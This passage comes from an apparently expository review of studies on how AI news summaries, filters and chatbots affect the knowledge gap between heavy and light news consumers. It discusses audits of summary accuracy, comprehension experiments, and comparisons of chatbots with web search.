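An assistant that brought every avoider back to the news might still do little to close the gap between heavy and light consumers, because most deliberate avoiders are not light consumers. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* makes this point, citing earlier research in which most people who strongly avoided the news had average or high news consumption. The Reuters Institute's figures also fit this, since about 42% of young people sometimes or often avoid the news, close to the worldwide figure for all ages. Only 64% of people aged 18 to 24 get news every day, compared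 with 87% of those aged 55 and over, so avoidance cannot explain most of that difference.

The Dutch survey described earlier gives a rough idea of how much winning avoiders back would help. A third of its "minimalists", who used little news of any kind, were regular avoiders, about twice the share in the full sample. This implies that about one in eight of the other respondents were regular avoiders, and that roughly two in five regular avoiders were minimalists.

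Suppose an assistant raised every regular avoider's score on a current affairs test by 5 points and changed nobody else's. The average score would rise by about 1.7 points among minimalists and 0.6 among everyone else, so the gap would narrow by only about one point. Even this is probably too hopeful, because minimalists who avoid the news often have other reasons for not following it. In the Spanish data, people with no interest in news were 2.5 times as likely to avoid it, and a shorter or gentler digest would not make them interested.

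Helping people who avoid the news can still be worthwhile. A nurse who follows the news closely but cannot bear more of it after a night shift benefits from a good digest, whether the knowledge gap grows or shrinks.

### When an assistant leaves subjects out

An assistant can also make it easier to avoid the news. People who avoid war coverage still hear the headlines on the radio or from a colleague. If they ask an assistant for a daily digest without the war, it can keep leaving the war out even after they have forgotten asking.

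Whether a filter leaves them knowing less depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose a weekly digest has ten stories and the filter removes three about a war. A reader who would otherwise have read all ten misses three, while one who would otherwise have given up on the news reads seven more. Heavy consumers are more likely to miss stories this way and light consumers to gain them, so filters might narrow the gap, partly by reducing what heavy consumers learn.

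The subjects that people want to leave out are central to public affairs. In their first survey, Altay and colleagues tested knowledge by asking for the date of the next European election, the name of a minister and the southernmost town in the Gaza Strip. Someone whose assistant left out war and politics could miss the news behind all three.

Filters can also reinforce themselves. Altay and colleagues describe a likely loop on social media, where platforms show people less news and people then look for less of it. An assistant that learns from what people ask could produce the same loop without anybody choosing a filter. If a person never asks about politics, nothing prompts the assistant to mention it, and the person has less and less to ask about.

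A better design might shorten the unwelcome subjects instead of removing them. With one sentence a week about the war, people would avoid most of the distress and still learn when a ceasefire had begun. They would also know enough to ask about it if they wanted to.

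## Summaries: how accurate they are and who learns from them

AI summaries also leave things out within a story. When a browser cuts a long article about a pension reform to ten sentences, it drops some facts, rewords the rest and sometimes adds background of its own. These changes affect L, the amount a reader learns from each story. Simpler wording may help people take in more, but a summary with fewer facts gives them less to take in. New wording can also introduce mistakes, for example if "may raise the retirement age" becomes "will raise the retirement age".

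### How accurate browser summaries are

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the summary features of three web browsers: Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Comet, made by the AI search company Perplexity. They collected 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets across the political spectrum. In February and March 2026, their software opened each article in each browser and asked for a summary, as an ordinary user would, producing 41,331 summaries.

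The researchers then had an AI model split the summaries into sentences and compare each sentence with the article. In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. When people checked 880 of the sentences by hand, they agreed with the model on 94%.

| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
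|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |

Edge was the most accurate browser sentence by sentence, but Comet produced far more summaries with no unsupported sentences. Either Comet's unsupported sentences are concentrated in fewer summaries or its summaries are shorter.

Few of the unsupported sentences were serious errors. Xia and colleagues estimate that 5% of them contained made-up claims, or less than 1% of all sentences. Most of the unsupported sentences were imprecise or added background that tended to be true. For light news consumers, that background may be the most useful part of the summary, even though it lowers the accuracy score.

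The score also does not measure omissions or whether the article itself was accurate. A summary of the pension reform that never mentioned the higher retirement age would still score 100% if every sentence in it matched the article.

The accuracy figures leave out a further problem with Chrome. When a page blocked its article with a test to prove that the visitor was human, Chrome sometimes produced a plausible summary anyway. The researchers discarded 628 Chrome summaries of such pages, compared with 14 from the other two browsers together. Ordinary readers see these tests less often than automated software does, but one who got such a summary might not realise that the browser had never had access to the article.

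### Why an earlier audit looked worse

A year earlier, AI had seemed much less reliable. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. They found significant problems in 45% of answers and problems with sources in 31%, figures the EBU was still citing in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The study also found major inaccuracies in 20% of answers, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers (EBU, 2025).

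Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Xia and colleagues counted sentences, while the broadcasters counted whole answers, and one bad sentence can spoil an answer. The summaries that people checked by hand averaged about ten sentences. If each sentence has a 2.5% chance of contradicting the article, and mistakes fall at random, the chance that a ten-sentence summary contains at least one contradiction is

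1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22%

That is close to the broadcasters' 20%. Depending on the browser, between 58% and 88% of the summaries had at least one unsupported sentence. So the browsers look better than the chatbots partly because of how faults are counted. The two measures still aren't equivalent, since many of the contradictions were trivial, such as a singular where the article had a plural.

The tasks differed too. To answer a question, an assistant has to find sources, choose between them and credit the right one, and the broadcasters found most of the problems in these steps. A browser that summarises an open page already has its source. Xia and colleagues also tested newer models, and tested them only in English.

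The two tests may reflect different stages of AI's improvement. The EBU and BBC report that assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, though they warn against directly comparing that study's results with their own.

Newer tests suggest that assistants now get most facts right but can still mislead. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, describes a test by NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They put false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia to chatbots and search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines, but AI summaries above search results did worse. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts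 right but still fail on context and judgement in ways that subtly support conspiracy theories.

### Calmer and less vivid than the articles

The browser summaries also changed the tone of the news. They were less angry than the original for 56.1% of articles that expressed anger, and they added anger to only 2.3% of articles that had none. Edge toned down 73% of angry articles, compared with 53% for Chrome and 42% for Comet. The summaries were more neutral than the original for 34.8% of negative articles.

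Fear was harder to remove. The browsers' summaries reduced it for 21.2% of the articles that expressed it and added it for 11.7% of those that didn't. About 78% of the articles expressed some fear, compared with 65% to 72% of the summaries, depending on the browser. People who avoid the news because it upsets them would therefore find summaries less angry, but most political news would still sound worrying. The fear figures are among the least certain in the audit, because the AI model's ratings matched a human reader's only 74% of the time.

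Summaries were slanted less often than the articles. About three in ten articles with a left-wing or right-wing slant got a less slanted summary, and 94.7% of neutral articles stayed neutral. The browsers toned down 41.2% of articles that favoured Republicans but only 22.6% of those that criticised them. Xia and colleagues suspect that the difference comes more from how journalists express praise and criticism than from a bias in the browsers, though they could not establish the cause.

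A calmer tone in summaries may disadvantage light consumers more than heavy ones. Xia and colleagues point out that framing and emotion can help readers judge how important or urgent an event is. Someone who has followed a health scandal for months knows that it matters even if the summary is flat, but someone reading about it for the first time has little besides the summary's tone to judge by.

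The summaries were clearer than the articles, but only 9.3% of the articles were hard to follow. Of those, 80.3% got a clearer summary. It matters more for light consumers that the summaries were less engaging. The researchers defined the most engaging articles as those vivid enough to interest people who rarely read the news. About 17% of the articles met that standard, but only 4% to 7% of the summaries did. The browsers' summaries therefore lost much of the writing most likely to keep light consumers reading.

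### Who can spot a mistake

A reader can catch a mistake in a summary by already knowing the facts or by checking the source. Few people check. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Browser summaries make checking easier, since the article is already open, but people ask for a summary to avoid reading the article.

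Readers then have only their prior knowledge to help them catch errors. If a summary says the wrong party proposed the pension reform, a heavy consumer will probably notice, while a light consumer may remember the wrong party. This is an inference, since none of these audits tested readers.

Heavy consumers read more summaries, though, and so come across more mistakes. Suppose they read ten summaries a week and light consumers read two. If each summary has ten sentences and 2.5% of sentences are contradicted, heavy consumers would see about 2.5 contradicted sentences a week and light consumers 0.5. If heavy consumers caught half of them and light consumers caught none, heavy consumers would believe 1.25 false statements a week and light consumers 0.5. But light consumers would believe twice as many per summary (0.25 against 0.125), so errors lower L more for them, even if heavy consumers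 believe more errors in total. This calculation doesn't cover the effects of millions of people reading the same mistake.

Errors of context may be the hardest to catch. When every fact in a summary is right, checking the facts won't show that the summary is misleading, and only a reader who knows the background will notice.

### Weak and strong readers

Accuracy shows what is available to learn, not who learns it. Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025), in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, tested AI on reading comprehension in March 2024. They analysed 195 Americans aged 18 to 22, each of whom read five passages from the ACT, a college entrance exam. One passage came without AI. The others came with four different tools built on GPT-4:

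- a summary that replaced the passage
- an outline that arranged the passage under headings
- a tutor chatbot that answered questions about it
- a "Socratic" chatbot that discussed the passage with the reader by asking questions

After each passage, people answered ten multiple-choice questions from the exam and couldn't look back at the text. The researchers called people weak readers if they scored below the median on the passage without AI, and strong readers if they scored at or above it. They also grouped people separately by their scores on the ACT or the similar SAT, which many had taken years earlier. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

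| Group | Number of people | No AI | Summary | Outline | Tutor | Socratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *By score without AI* | | | | | | |
| Weak readers | 71 | 44.9 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| Strong readers | 124 | 82.5 | 66.5 | 72.4 | 75.1 | 76.3 |
| *By exam result* | | | | | | |
| Low | 71 | 66.2 | 61.5 | 67.3 | 66.9 | 71.7 |
| Never took the exam | 53 | 62.1 | 56.8 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 70.2 |
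| High | 71 | 76.5 | 67.6 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 72.1 |

The top two rows seem to show that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong readers. Every tool raised weak readers' scores and lowered strong readers' scores, and summaries caused the largest drop among strong readers. With a summary, the gap fell from 37.6 points to 11.1.

Much of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. A score on ten questions depends partly on luck. Some people land in the weak group because they got a passage on a dull subject or guessed badly, and they would do better on almost any other passage, with or without AI. Some people in the strong group were lucky and would do worse on another passage.

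The size of this effect depends on how closely a person's score on one passage predicts their score on another. If the correlation between the two is r,

expected score on another passage = average + r × (first score − average)

The overall average score without AI was 68.8. If the correlation between a person's scores on two passages read without AI is 0.4, a plausible but invented figure for such a short test, weak readers would score about 59.2 on a second passage without AI and strong readers about 74.3. With the summary, they actually scored 55.4 and 66.5. On this assumption, the summary lowered weak readers' scores by about 4 points and strong readers' by about 8. A second passage without AI would have made the assumption unnecessary, but each person read only one passage that way.

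The split by exam result is a better test, because people took the exam years before and luck on the passage without AI could not have affected it. In that comparison, the apparent benefit to weak readers disappeared, and all three groups scored lower with the summary than without AI. The drop was 4.7 points among people with low exam results, 5.3 among those who never took the exam and 8.9 among those with high results. Only the last difference was statistically significant.

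Etkin and colleagues also report a strong negative correlation (−0.785) between people's scores without AI and how much AI helped them. Regression to the mean affects this figure too. They calculated the benefit relative to the score without AI, so a lucky score without AI makes the benefit look smaller.

The summary lowered comprehension, probably more for strong readers than for weak ones, so any narrowing of the gap between them was levelling down. The lower comprehension is unsurprising, since the exam questions covered the whole passage and the summary did not. The Socratic chatbot, which left the full passage on the screen, was the only tool that significantly helped people with low exam results and those who never took the exam.

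The experiment provides little evidence about people who really struggle to read, because even the participants with low exam results tended to score above the national average. Everybody also had to read the passages, which were exam texts, so people's interest in the subject mattered less than it does with news.

### Summaries that contain the same facts

AI summaries do better when the human-written text they are compared with is equally short. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run with Americans in 2024. In the first, 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 in either a ChatGPT summary or a blog post by experts at the University of Washington. In the second, 1,912 people read about the strike and about student protests that began in 1968, in either ChatGPT summaries or Wikipedia articles that the researchers had trimmed to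 the same length. All participants answered factual questions immediately after reading.

People who read the AI text scored 0.48 standard deviations higher in both experiments than those who read the human one. A difference that size puts the average reader of the AI text above about two-thirds of the people who read the human text. Neither telling people that AI had written the text nor giving the summary a political slant made a significant difference.

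The second experiment is more convincing. In the first, Karell and colleagues gave ChatGPT the test questions and answers, which the writers of the blog post never had, and told it to include the information. In the second, they used only questions that people could answer from any of the texts. The AI summaries had shorter sentences and scored as more readable, which probably explains much of their advantage.

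The gains were similar across levels of education, income and digital literacy. If the same is true for news, AI summaries raise L for everyone without narrowing the gap. Karell and colleagues think AI may widen existing inequalities more through unequal access than through differences in how much people learn from the text.

The sample probably underrepresents the least interested readers, because the researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a text of several hundred words. The cutoff made sense for testing what readers learn, but many people spend less time than that on a news story.

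AI summaries may also change readers' opinions as well as teach them facts. *GPT-4o Summaries of Historical Events Pushed Readers Toward More Liberal Conclusions* (2026) describes what appears to be the same second experiment, with the same number of participants. People who read the AI summaries came away with more liberal views than those who read Wikipedia, although the researchers had not asked ChatGPT for any slant in those summaries.

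### What people remember days later

Most of these tests took place minutes after reading. For *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (2025), Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues waited three days before testing. They had 405 pupils aged 14 and 15, at seven schools in England, study two short history texts, on apartheid and the Cuban Missile Crisis. Every pupil studied one text with an AI chatbot. For the other text, some pupils took notes and others took notes and used the chatbot. The researchers analysed the results of 344 pupils, who had not known that there would be a test.

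Pupils remembered more when they took notes than when they used only the chatbot. They averaged 10.8 out of 20 with notes and 8.8 with the chatbot on questions about facts in the text, and 4.9 and 4.0 out of 12 on questions that required them to connect ideas. Using both was also better than using the chatbot alone, but by less, with averages of 9.7 against 9.0 on facts and 4.1 against 3.8 on connecting ideas.

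Few people take notes on the news, and no pupils in the experiment only read the text, so the results do not show that AI is worse than ordinary reading. The chatbot also ran on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model at the time. The researchers had hoped to compare different kinds of pupil but could not recruit enough of them, so it is unclear whether those who knew least lost or gained the most.

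The pupils' opinions are more relevant to news. They rated the chatbot as more helpful than note-taking, and 42% preferred it, while 27% preferred notes. Half of those who preferred the chatbot alone to the chatbot with notes said this was because it did the work for them. As with news on social media, people may think they learn more from an easy format than they do.

### How much a short text gives up

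Summaries appeal mainly because they save time, so how much people learn per minute matters as well as how much they learn in total. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, measured both for science news. They asked 30 undergraduates in science and technology subjects six questions about each of 30 research findings, before and after the students read about it. Groups of students rotated between three formats: a news article by a journalist, the abstract (the summary at the start of a research paper), and a post or thread on X.

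| Text | Points gained out of 100 | Reading time in seconds | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 59 | 168 | 21 |
| Abstract | 54 | 92 | 35 |
| Post or thread on X | 27 | 36 | 44 |

People learned the most from news articles, which also took the longest to read. They learned less than half as much from posts, but more than twice as much per minute. The difference between articles and abstracts was too small to be reliable, and abstracts had an advantage because the researchers took the questions from them.

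People wrote all of these texts, and the students were probably better at reading about science than most light news consumers. Soós and colleagues did not compare different kinds of reader. The figures can still be a rough guide to what people lose and save by reading something shorter.

Soós and colleagues also tried to make AI better at teaching readers. They trained a small model on AI-written science articles that had performed well with simulated readers, then tested its articles on real people against those of a strong AI system without that training. To compare readers with different starting points, they used a measure called normalised gain:

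normalised gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (maximum score − score before)

Normalised gain is the share of previously unknown material that a reader learned. It partly corrects for the ceiling effects that Ettema and Kline described. A heavy consumer who goes from 80 to 90 out of 100 and a light consumer who goes from 20 to 60 both have a normalised gain of 0.5, although the light consumer gained four times as many points.

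The trained model's articles produced a slightly higher normalised gain than the other system's, 0.78 compared with 0.72. The difference in raw points gained, 45.7 against 44.6, could easily be chance. An AI judge's ratings of an article's accuracy, completeness and clarity were only weakly related to how much people learned from it, so a summary can do well in an audit and still teach people little.

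### Whether the summary replaces an article

People who read a summary instead of an article lose what the article would have taught them, which is R in the accounting rule. R is zero if they would not have read an article anyway.

The science figures give a rough idea of the sums involved. Suppose an AI summary teaches as much as a post on X (27 points) and a full article teaches 59. If a share s of the summaries people read replace an article they would have read, the average change in knowledge per summary is

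27 − 59 × s

People know more overall as long as s is below 27 ÷ 59, or 46%. If the summary is as good as an abstract, that limit rises to 92%, so a better summary can replace many more articles before people know less overall.

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, each Google AI summary replaced about 0.23 visits to outside websites, which suggests that s is well below 46% for searches in general. If every lost visit had meant reading a full article, the average change would be 27 − 59 × 0.23, or a gain of about 13 points. This assumes that people read the summary, which many won't, and that news searches work like other searches.

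The average also hides the difference between heavy and light news consumers. If heavy consumers would otherwise have read the article in seven cases out of ten, and light consumers in one out of ten, heavy consumers lose about 14 points per summary and light consumers gain about 21. The gap narrows by about 35 points, but about 14 of those come from heavy consumers learning less.

Heavy consumers can avoid that loss by using the time they save. A post took 132 seconds less to read than an article, which is enough time to read three more posts. Somebody who replaced one article with four posts would lose 32 points on the first story but gain 81 on the other three. If heavy consumers did this, the gap with light consumers could widen again.

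Whether a summary replaces an article depends largely on where it appears. Many people who press the summary button in a browser would otherwise have read at least part of the article, so the summary is more likely to reduce what they learn. Summaries above search results or in phone alerts also reach people who would never have opened the article, and who gain from the summary only if it is accurate. The poor results for search summaries in the NPR and NewsGuard test are therefore more worrying than similar results for browser summaries would be.

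## Asking questions: what people learn from chatbots

A summary gives every reader the same text, but a chatbot's answer depends on the question. This could favour light news consumers, who can ask about anything unfamiliar, or heavy consumers, who know what is worth asking. In several experiments people learned about as much from a chatbot as from a web search. There is less evidence on who learns most, partly because some researchers asked people how much they had learned instead of testing them.

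### Chatbots compared with web search

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran trials with 2,858 people in Britain, using AI models from 2024. In the main trial, described in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine that showed no AI summaries. The other participants used chatbots that the researchers had instructed to be persuasive or to agree with the user.

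In UK AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, people rated their agreement with 16 statements on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after doing research. Half of the statements were true and came from reports by British think tanks, and the other half were false. The statements covered climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. The researchers randomly assigned each person two of these four topics to research. The other two topics showed how much people's ratings changed without research.

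Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, especially on the topics they had researched. The gains were about equal, and chatbot users took slightly less time (17.9 minutes compared with 19.8). This was true of all four topics.

The paper's title makes it sound more certain than it is that the gains were equal. A small trial can easily miss a difference, so failing to find one does not show that two tools are equally good. Researchers therefore define a band of differences too small to matter, then calculate an interval, the range of differences that fit the data. If the whole interval is inside the band, the tools count as equivalent. If it is entirely outside, they differ. If it is only partly inside, the question is undecided.

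Luettgau and colleagues set the band for equivalence in advance at −0.05 to 0.05. Their interval ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so by the usual rule the trial did not establish that chatbots and search are equivalent. On the scale of their statistical model, 0.05 is a change of about 5% in the odds that somebody gives a higher rating, so even the ends of the interval are modest differences. The interval extends 0.11 on either side of its midpoint, and intervals like this shrink with the square root of the number of participants. Even if the two tools were exactly equal, the researchers would have needed about five times as many people, or roughly (0.11 ÷ 0.05)², to fit the interval inside the band.

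The evidence for equal gains comes instead from a comparison of statistical models. The researchers tested whether treating chatbot users and searchers separately explained the ratings well enough to justify a more complex model. Such a comparison can favor the simpler model either because the tools are equally good or because the trial is too small to detect a modest difference. The safest conclusion is that the chatbots were not much better or worse than search.

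The trial also tested knowledge of long-running issues rather than news. Luettgau and colleagues point out that they did not study newer chatbots, which can usually search the web, and that most search engines now show AI summaries. Chatbots and search engines have therefore become more alike since the trial.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey report two experiments with nationally representative American samples, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or neither. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantially from Google users in either respect. Most of the benefit therefore came from looking the subject up, whichever tool people used. Taylor and Richey also report that people who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood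 the material better than Google users. If people could choose how much to engage, those who engaged directly may simply have been more diligent.

### When people have to explain what they learned

Making an argument takes more understanding than rating a statement. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a claim, such as that schools should require uniforms or that social media is good for society. They then researched the claim with a search engine or a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, listed arguments again and explained their own opinion.

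Chatbot users came up with 2.77 new arguments on average and search users with 2.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups' explanations also scored almost the same for reasoning (2.82 and 2.85 out of 4). But chatbot users spent about eight minutes on their research, and search users about five and a half. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen suggest that people may have taken longer with the chatbot because they found it more engaging or had to read long answers.

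This study was designed to detect only moderate or large differences. Nearly nine in ten participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and seven in ten lived in sub-Saharan Africa. The topics were also familiar, so many participants probably already knew the main arguments. A larger difference is still possible among less educated people or on a new subject.

Two other sets of experiments were less favourable to chatbots. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, randomly assigned people to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google for eight days. Google users removed AI summaries by adding a short code to each search. Everyone then took a test with nine multiple-choice questions and four open-ended tasks, such as improving a meal plan. ChatGPT users did worse on average, especially on tasks that involved applying or evaluating what they had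 learned.

The researchers give two reasons. ChatGPT tended to produce finished products, such as a meal plan, rather than the principles behind them. People also asked it narrower questions and explored less of the subject. A news chatbot could have the same effect. Someone who asks how a pension reform affects them may get a clear answer about their own retirement age and never learn why the government is changing it.

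Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* describes experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, in which people who read a chatbot's summary gained shallower knowledge than people who used web links. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen count 10,462 participants in total. In one experiment, about 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Only about one in four clicked on any link, and their knowledge was no deeper.

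These studies conflict less than they seem to. A short, direct answer can teach people enough to judge whether a claim is true. To evaluate a plan or advise somebody else, they also need to know how the facts fit together, which they may learn better by reading several sources. The length of the studies may matter as well, since Mittal and colleagues gave people eight days to form habits, while the British trial took less than half an hour. If this explanation is right, chatbots would teach people the main facts of a news story about as well as search does, but its background less well.

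### Tests taken with the chatbot open

A third comparison shows how hard it can be to separate learning from looking things up. California's voters voted on several proposed laws in November 2024, and the state sent them a 144-page guide. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that answered questions using only that guide. They randomly gave 1,463 voters either the chatbot or the guide, and asked them questions about a proposal on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties.

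People could use the chatbot or guide during the first quiz and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Basic questions covered the opening pages on a proposal, and in-depth questions covered later pages. A week later, 1,169 of the voters took a similar quiz without the chatbot or guide.

| Quiz | Correct with the guide | Correct with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions, source open | 82.1% | 81.2% |
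| In-depth questions, source open | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| All questions a week later, no source | 66.2% | 65.9% |

The chatbot helped people find details deep in the guide, and they answered the in-depth questions about seven seconds faster. A week later the advantage had disappeared. The first quiz therefore mostly measured how well the chatbot found answers, rather than what people had learned. More than a third of people's messages to the chatbot were pasted quiz questions.

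The chatbot can still help a voter who keeps it open while filling in a postal ballot, when finding the right answer may be enough. But public knowledge consists largely of things people can use without looking them up, for example when they hear a politician make a false claim. On that measure, the chatbot was no better than the guide.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Some studies of chatbots measure only how much people believe they have learned, not how much they have actually learned. The difference matters because people who feel well informed may stop looking for news.

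*In pursuit of informed voters* (2026), a paper by Dutch researchers, measured both how much people felt they knew and how much they actually knew when using voting advice applications. These ask people for their views on a list of policy statements and show which parties agree with them. Some people got a version with a chatbot that could explain the statements. In a laboratory experiment with 93 students, those with the chatbot felt more knowledgeable than those without it, but did no better on factual questions. A second experiment, with a more varied group of 144 people, produced largely the same results, regardless of their political sophistication.

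A small study can miss modest gains in knowledge, and the students used the chatbot for only about 45% of the statements. But the study was large enough to detect that they felt better informed. Anyone relying on the students' own reports would have concluded that the chatbot taught them something.

In *The News with ChatGPT*, researchers randomly assigned 921 people in the United States and India to look for news in one of four formats. Those who used GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at telling true information from false, especially if they used it as a conversational chatbot. The researchers also compared 592,008 articles found by GPT-4o News and Google News. GPT-4o's were less relevant and more controversial, which might explain part of the result.

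The effects also differed by gender. Participants who were not men gained more knowledge than men but lost more of their ability to spot falsehoods. Jaidka and Furniturewala warn in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, apparently a later version of the same study, that such tools can widen gender gaps in political knowledge. The same tool might seem to narrow those gaps if judged by what people thought they had learned.

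In the California study, chatbot users were about half as likely as guide users to be very sure of a wrong answer to an in-depth question. Ash and colleagues conclude that the chatbot made people better judges of their own performance. But it also cut the share of wrong answers by more than half, from 24.3% to 10.6%, which left fewer to be overconfident about. Chatbot users may have been just as sure as guide users of the mistakes they did make.

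People do not always overrate what chatbots teach them. In "Search or Chat?", chatbot users and search users learned about the same amount and gave almost the same rating for how much they had learned. The risk of overrating seems greatest when a chatbot makes a subject feel easier without adding much to what people know.

### Who learns most from a conversation

No experiment has yet compared how much light and heavy news consumers learn from a chatbot, but some studies have examined political confidence, education and experience with chatbots.

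Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, analysed 397 conversations between 152 people and a chatbot about issues such as crime and unemployment in the United States and India. The chatbot acted as a tutor, using a set of news articles to explain one idea at a time and asking questions to make people think. People took the same knowledge test before and after talking to the chatbot, and rated their confidence both times.

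The researchers also measured political efficacy, how far people feel able to understand and take part in politics. Longer conversations went with larger gains in knowledge among people with high efficacy, but not reliably among people with low efficacy. The researchers found a similar pattern when they compared people who used more words that suggest reflection, such as "realise" or "understand", with those who used few.

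If confident users learn more from follow-up questions, chatbots would tend to widen the knowledge gap, because heavy news consumers are probably more confident that they can understand politics. Suppose the first answer teaches everyone 3 points, and each follow-up question adds 1 point for confident users and nothing for others. After four of them, confident users have gained 7 points and others 3, and the whole difference comes from the follow-up questions.

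People with low efficacy tended to become more confident when they said they were confused or asked for help, but doing so made no difference to the confidence of people with high efficacy. Together, these results suggest that a chatbot can make people with low efficacy more confident about politics without teaching them more, though the study was not designed to test that.

Furniturewala and colleagues also found that chatbots that explained more raised people's confidence but did not directly raise their knowledge. They argue that explanations improve knowledge only if they make people think harder. But their published figure for this indirect effect is negative, which would mean that more explanation went with smaller gains in knowledge. Either way, longer explanations alone do not seem to help people learn.

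All of these are associations. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains why even a randomised experiment may not show whether they are causal. Researchers can decide at random who talks to a chatbot, but each person still shapes the conversation. A curious person may ask more questions than a bored one. If the curious person learns more, the extra questions may have helped, or curious people may learn more from anything. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to control the length of conversations, for example by ending some early.

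Less educated people may benefit more from a chatbot than better educated people, at least by their own account. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) studied 331 people in Germany who were given a voting-advice chatbot built on GPT-4o in the week before the 2024 European elections. People could ask it anything about the election, then give their views on policy statements and see which parties agreed. Afterwards, they rated their learning on a scale from 1 to 7.

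The odds of giving a higher rating were about twice as high among people without a degree as among those with at least a master's. The odds were also 2.4 times as high among daily chatbot users as among people who rarely or never used one. Because better educated people in Germany were more likely to use AI, the second difference could offset some of the first. A chatbot that helps less educated users most could still favour better educated people if they are the ones who know how to use it.

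Zhu and colleagues did not test what people knew, so the ratings may partly reflect enthusiasm. People with a positive view of AI had about three times the odds of reporting a larger gain as people with a negative view. People with a master's degree may also have judged the chatbot more strictly because they had more to compare it with. The participants were not typical German voters. Their median age was 30, and 88% had already used Germany's main voting advice application, compared with an estimated 37% of eligible voters.

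A more reliable sign that less informed people benefit comes from California. After the first quiz, Ash and colleagues asked people how much money they would want to answer one more question. A person who expects the question to take more effort should ask for more. Among people who had known little about the proposal beforehand, those with the chatbot asked for about 6 cents less than those with the guide, who wanted 47 cents on average. Among people without a college education, the difference was about 12 cents. Better informed people asked for about the same amount whether they had the chatbot or the guide.

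However, this happened only among people who saw their quiz scores. Without that feedback, the chatbot made no reliable difference for any group. Less informed people may not notice that a chatbot is helping them without such feedback, which they don't get when they ask about the news at home. The 12-cent figure is also uncertain because only 123 people without a college education saw their scores. It measures how much effort people expected to need, not how much they learned.

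### Why asking a good question takes prior knowledge

Participants in experiments are often given a question to ask, while people at home first have to notice that there is something to ask. The California voters could paste in questions from the quiz, and the British participants already had a topic and a list of statements to think about.

Someone who has followed the news about a pension reform might ask a chatbot whether the higher retirement age applies to people who started work at 16, and get a precise answer to a question that many articles never address. Someone who has heard only that "something is happening with pensions" might ask what it is and get an overview. The overview may teach the second person more, since all of it is new to them.

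Knowledge also helps people decide what to ask next. Somebody who knows that the previous government promised not to raise the retirement age can ask why the policy changed, while others may accept a chatbot's overview as the whole story. This is probably one reason longer conversations helped only some people in the study by Furniturewala and colleagues.

Studies of web search have similarly found that people who used more technical terms in their searches, or could write more complex ones, tended to learn more. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, who cite these studies, caution that the findings may not apply to chatbots, which can understand a vague question and reply with the terms the person lacked. A chatbot can therefore reduce how much people need to know to get started.

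People in the German voting-advice study found this useful. One interviewee was very interested in politics but found it hard to phrase good Google searches, and preferred the chatbot for exploring a topic. Others liked being able to ask what a term meant as soon as it came up.

Participants' questions show that they still needed some prior knowledge. Of the 555 messages they sent before the guided part, 31% were about a particular party and 23% about a particular topic. Even a basic question such as "What does the CDU stand for?" requires knowing that the CDU is a party. A quarter of the messages had nothing to do with the election, and some were just greetings, even though researchers had asked participants to discuss the election and it was only a week away.

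A chatbot can reduce this problem by suggesting questions. The tutor in "Learning Through Dialogue" raised the next idea itself, and the German chatbot took people through a list of policy statements once they ran out of questions. The user then has to choose or react, which requires less knowledge than coming up with a question unaided.

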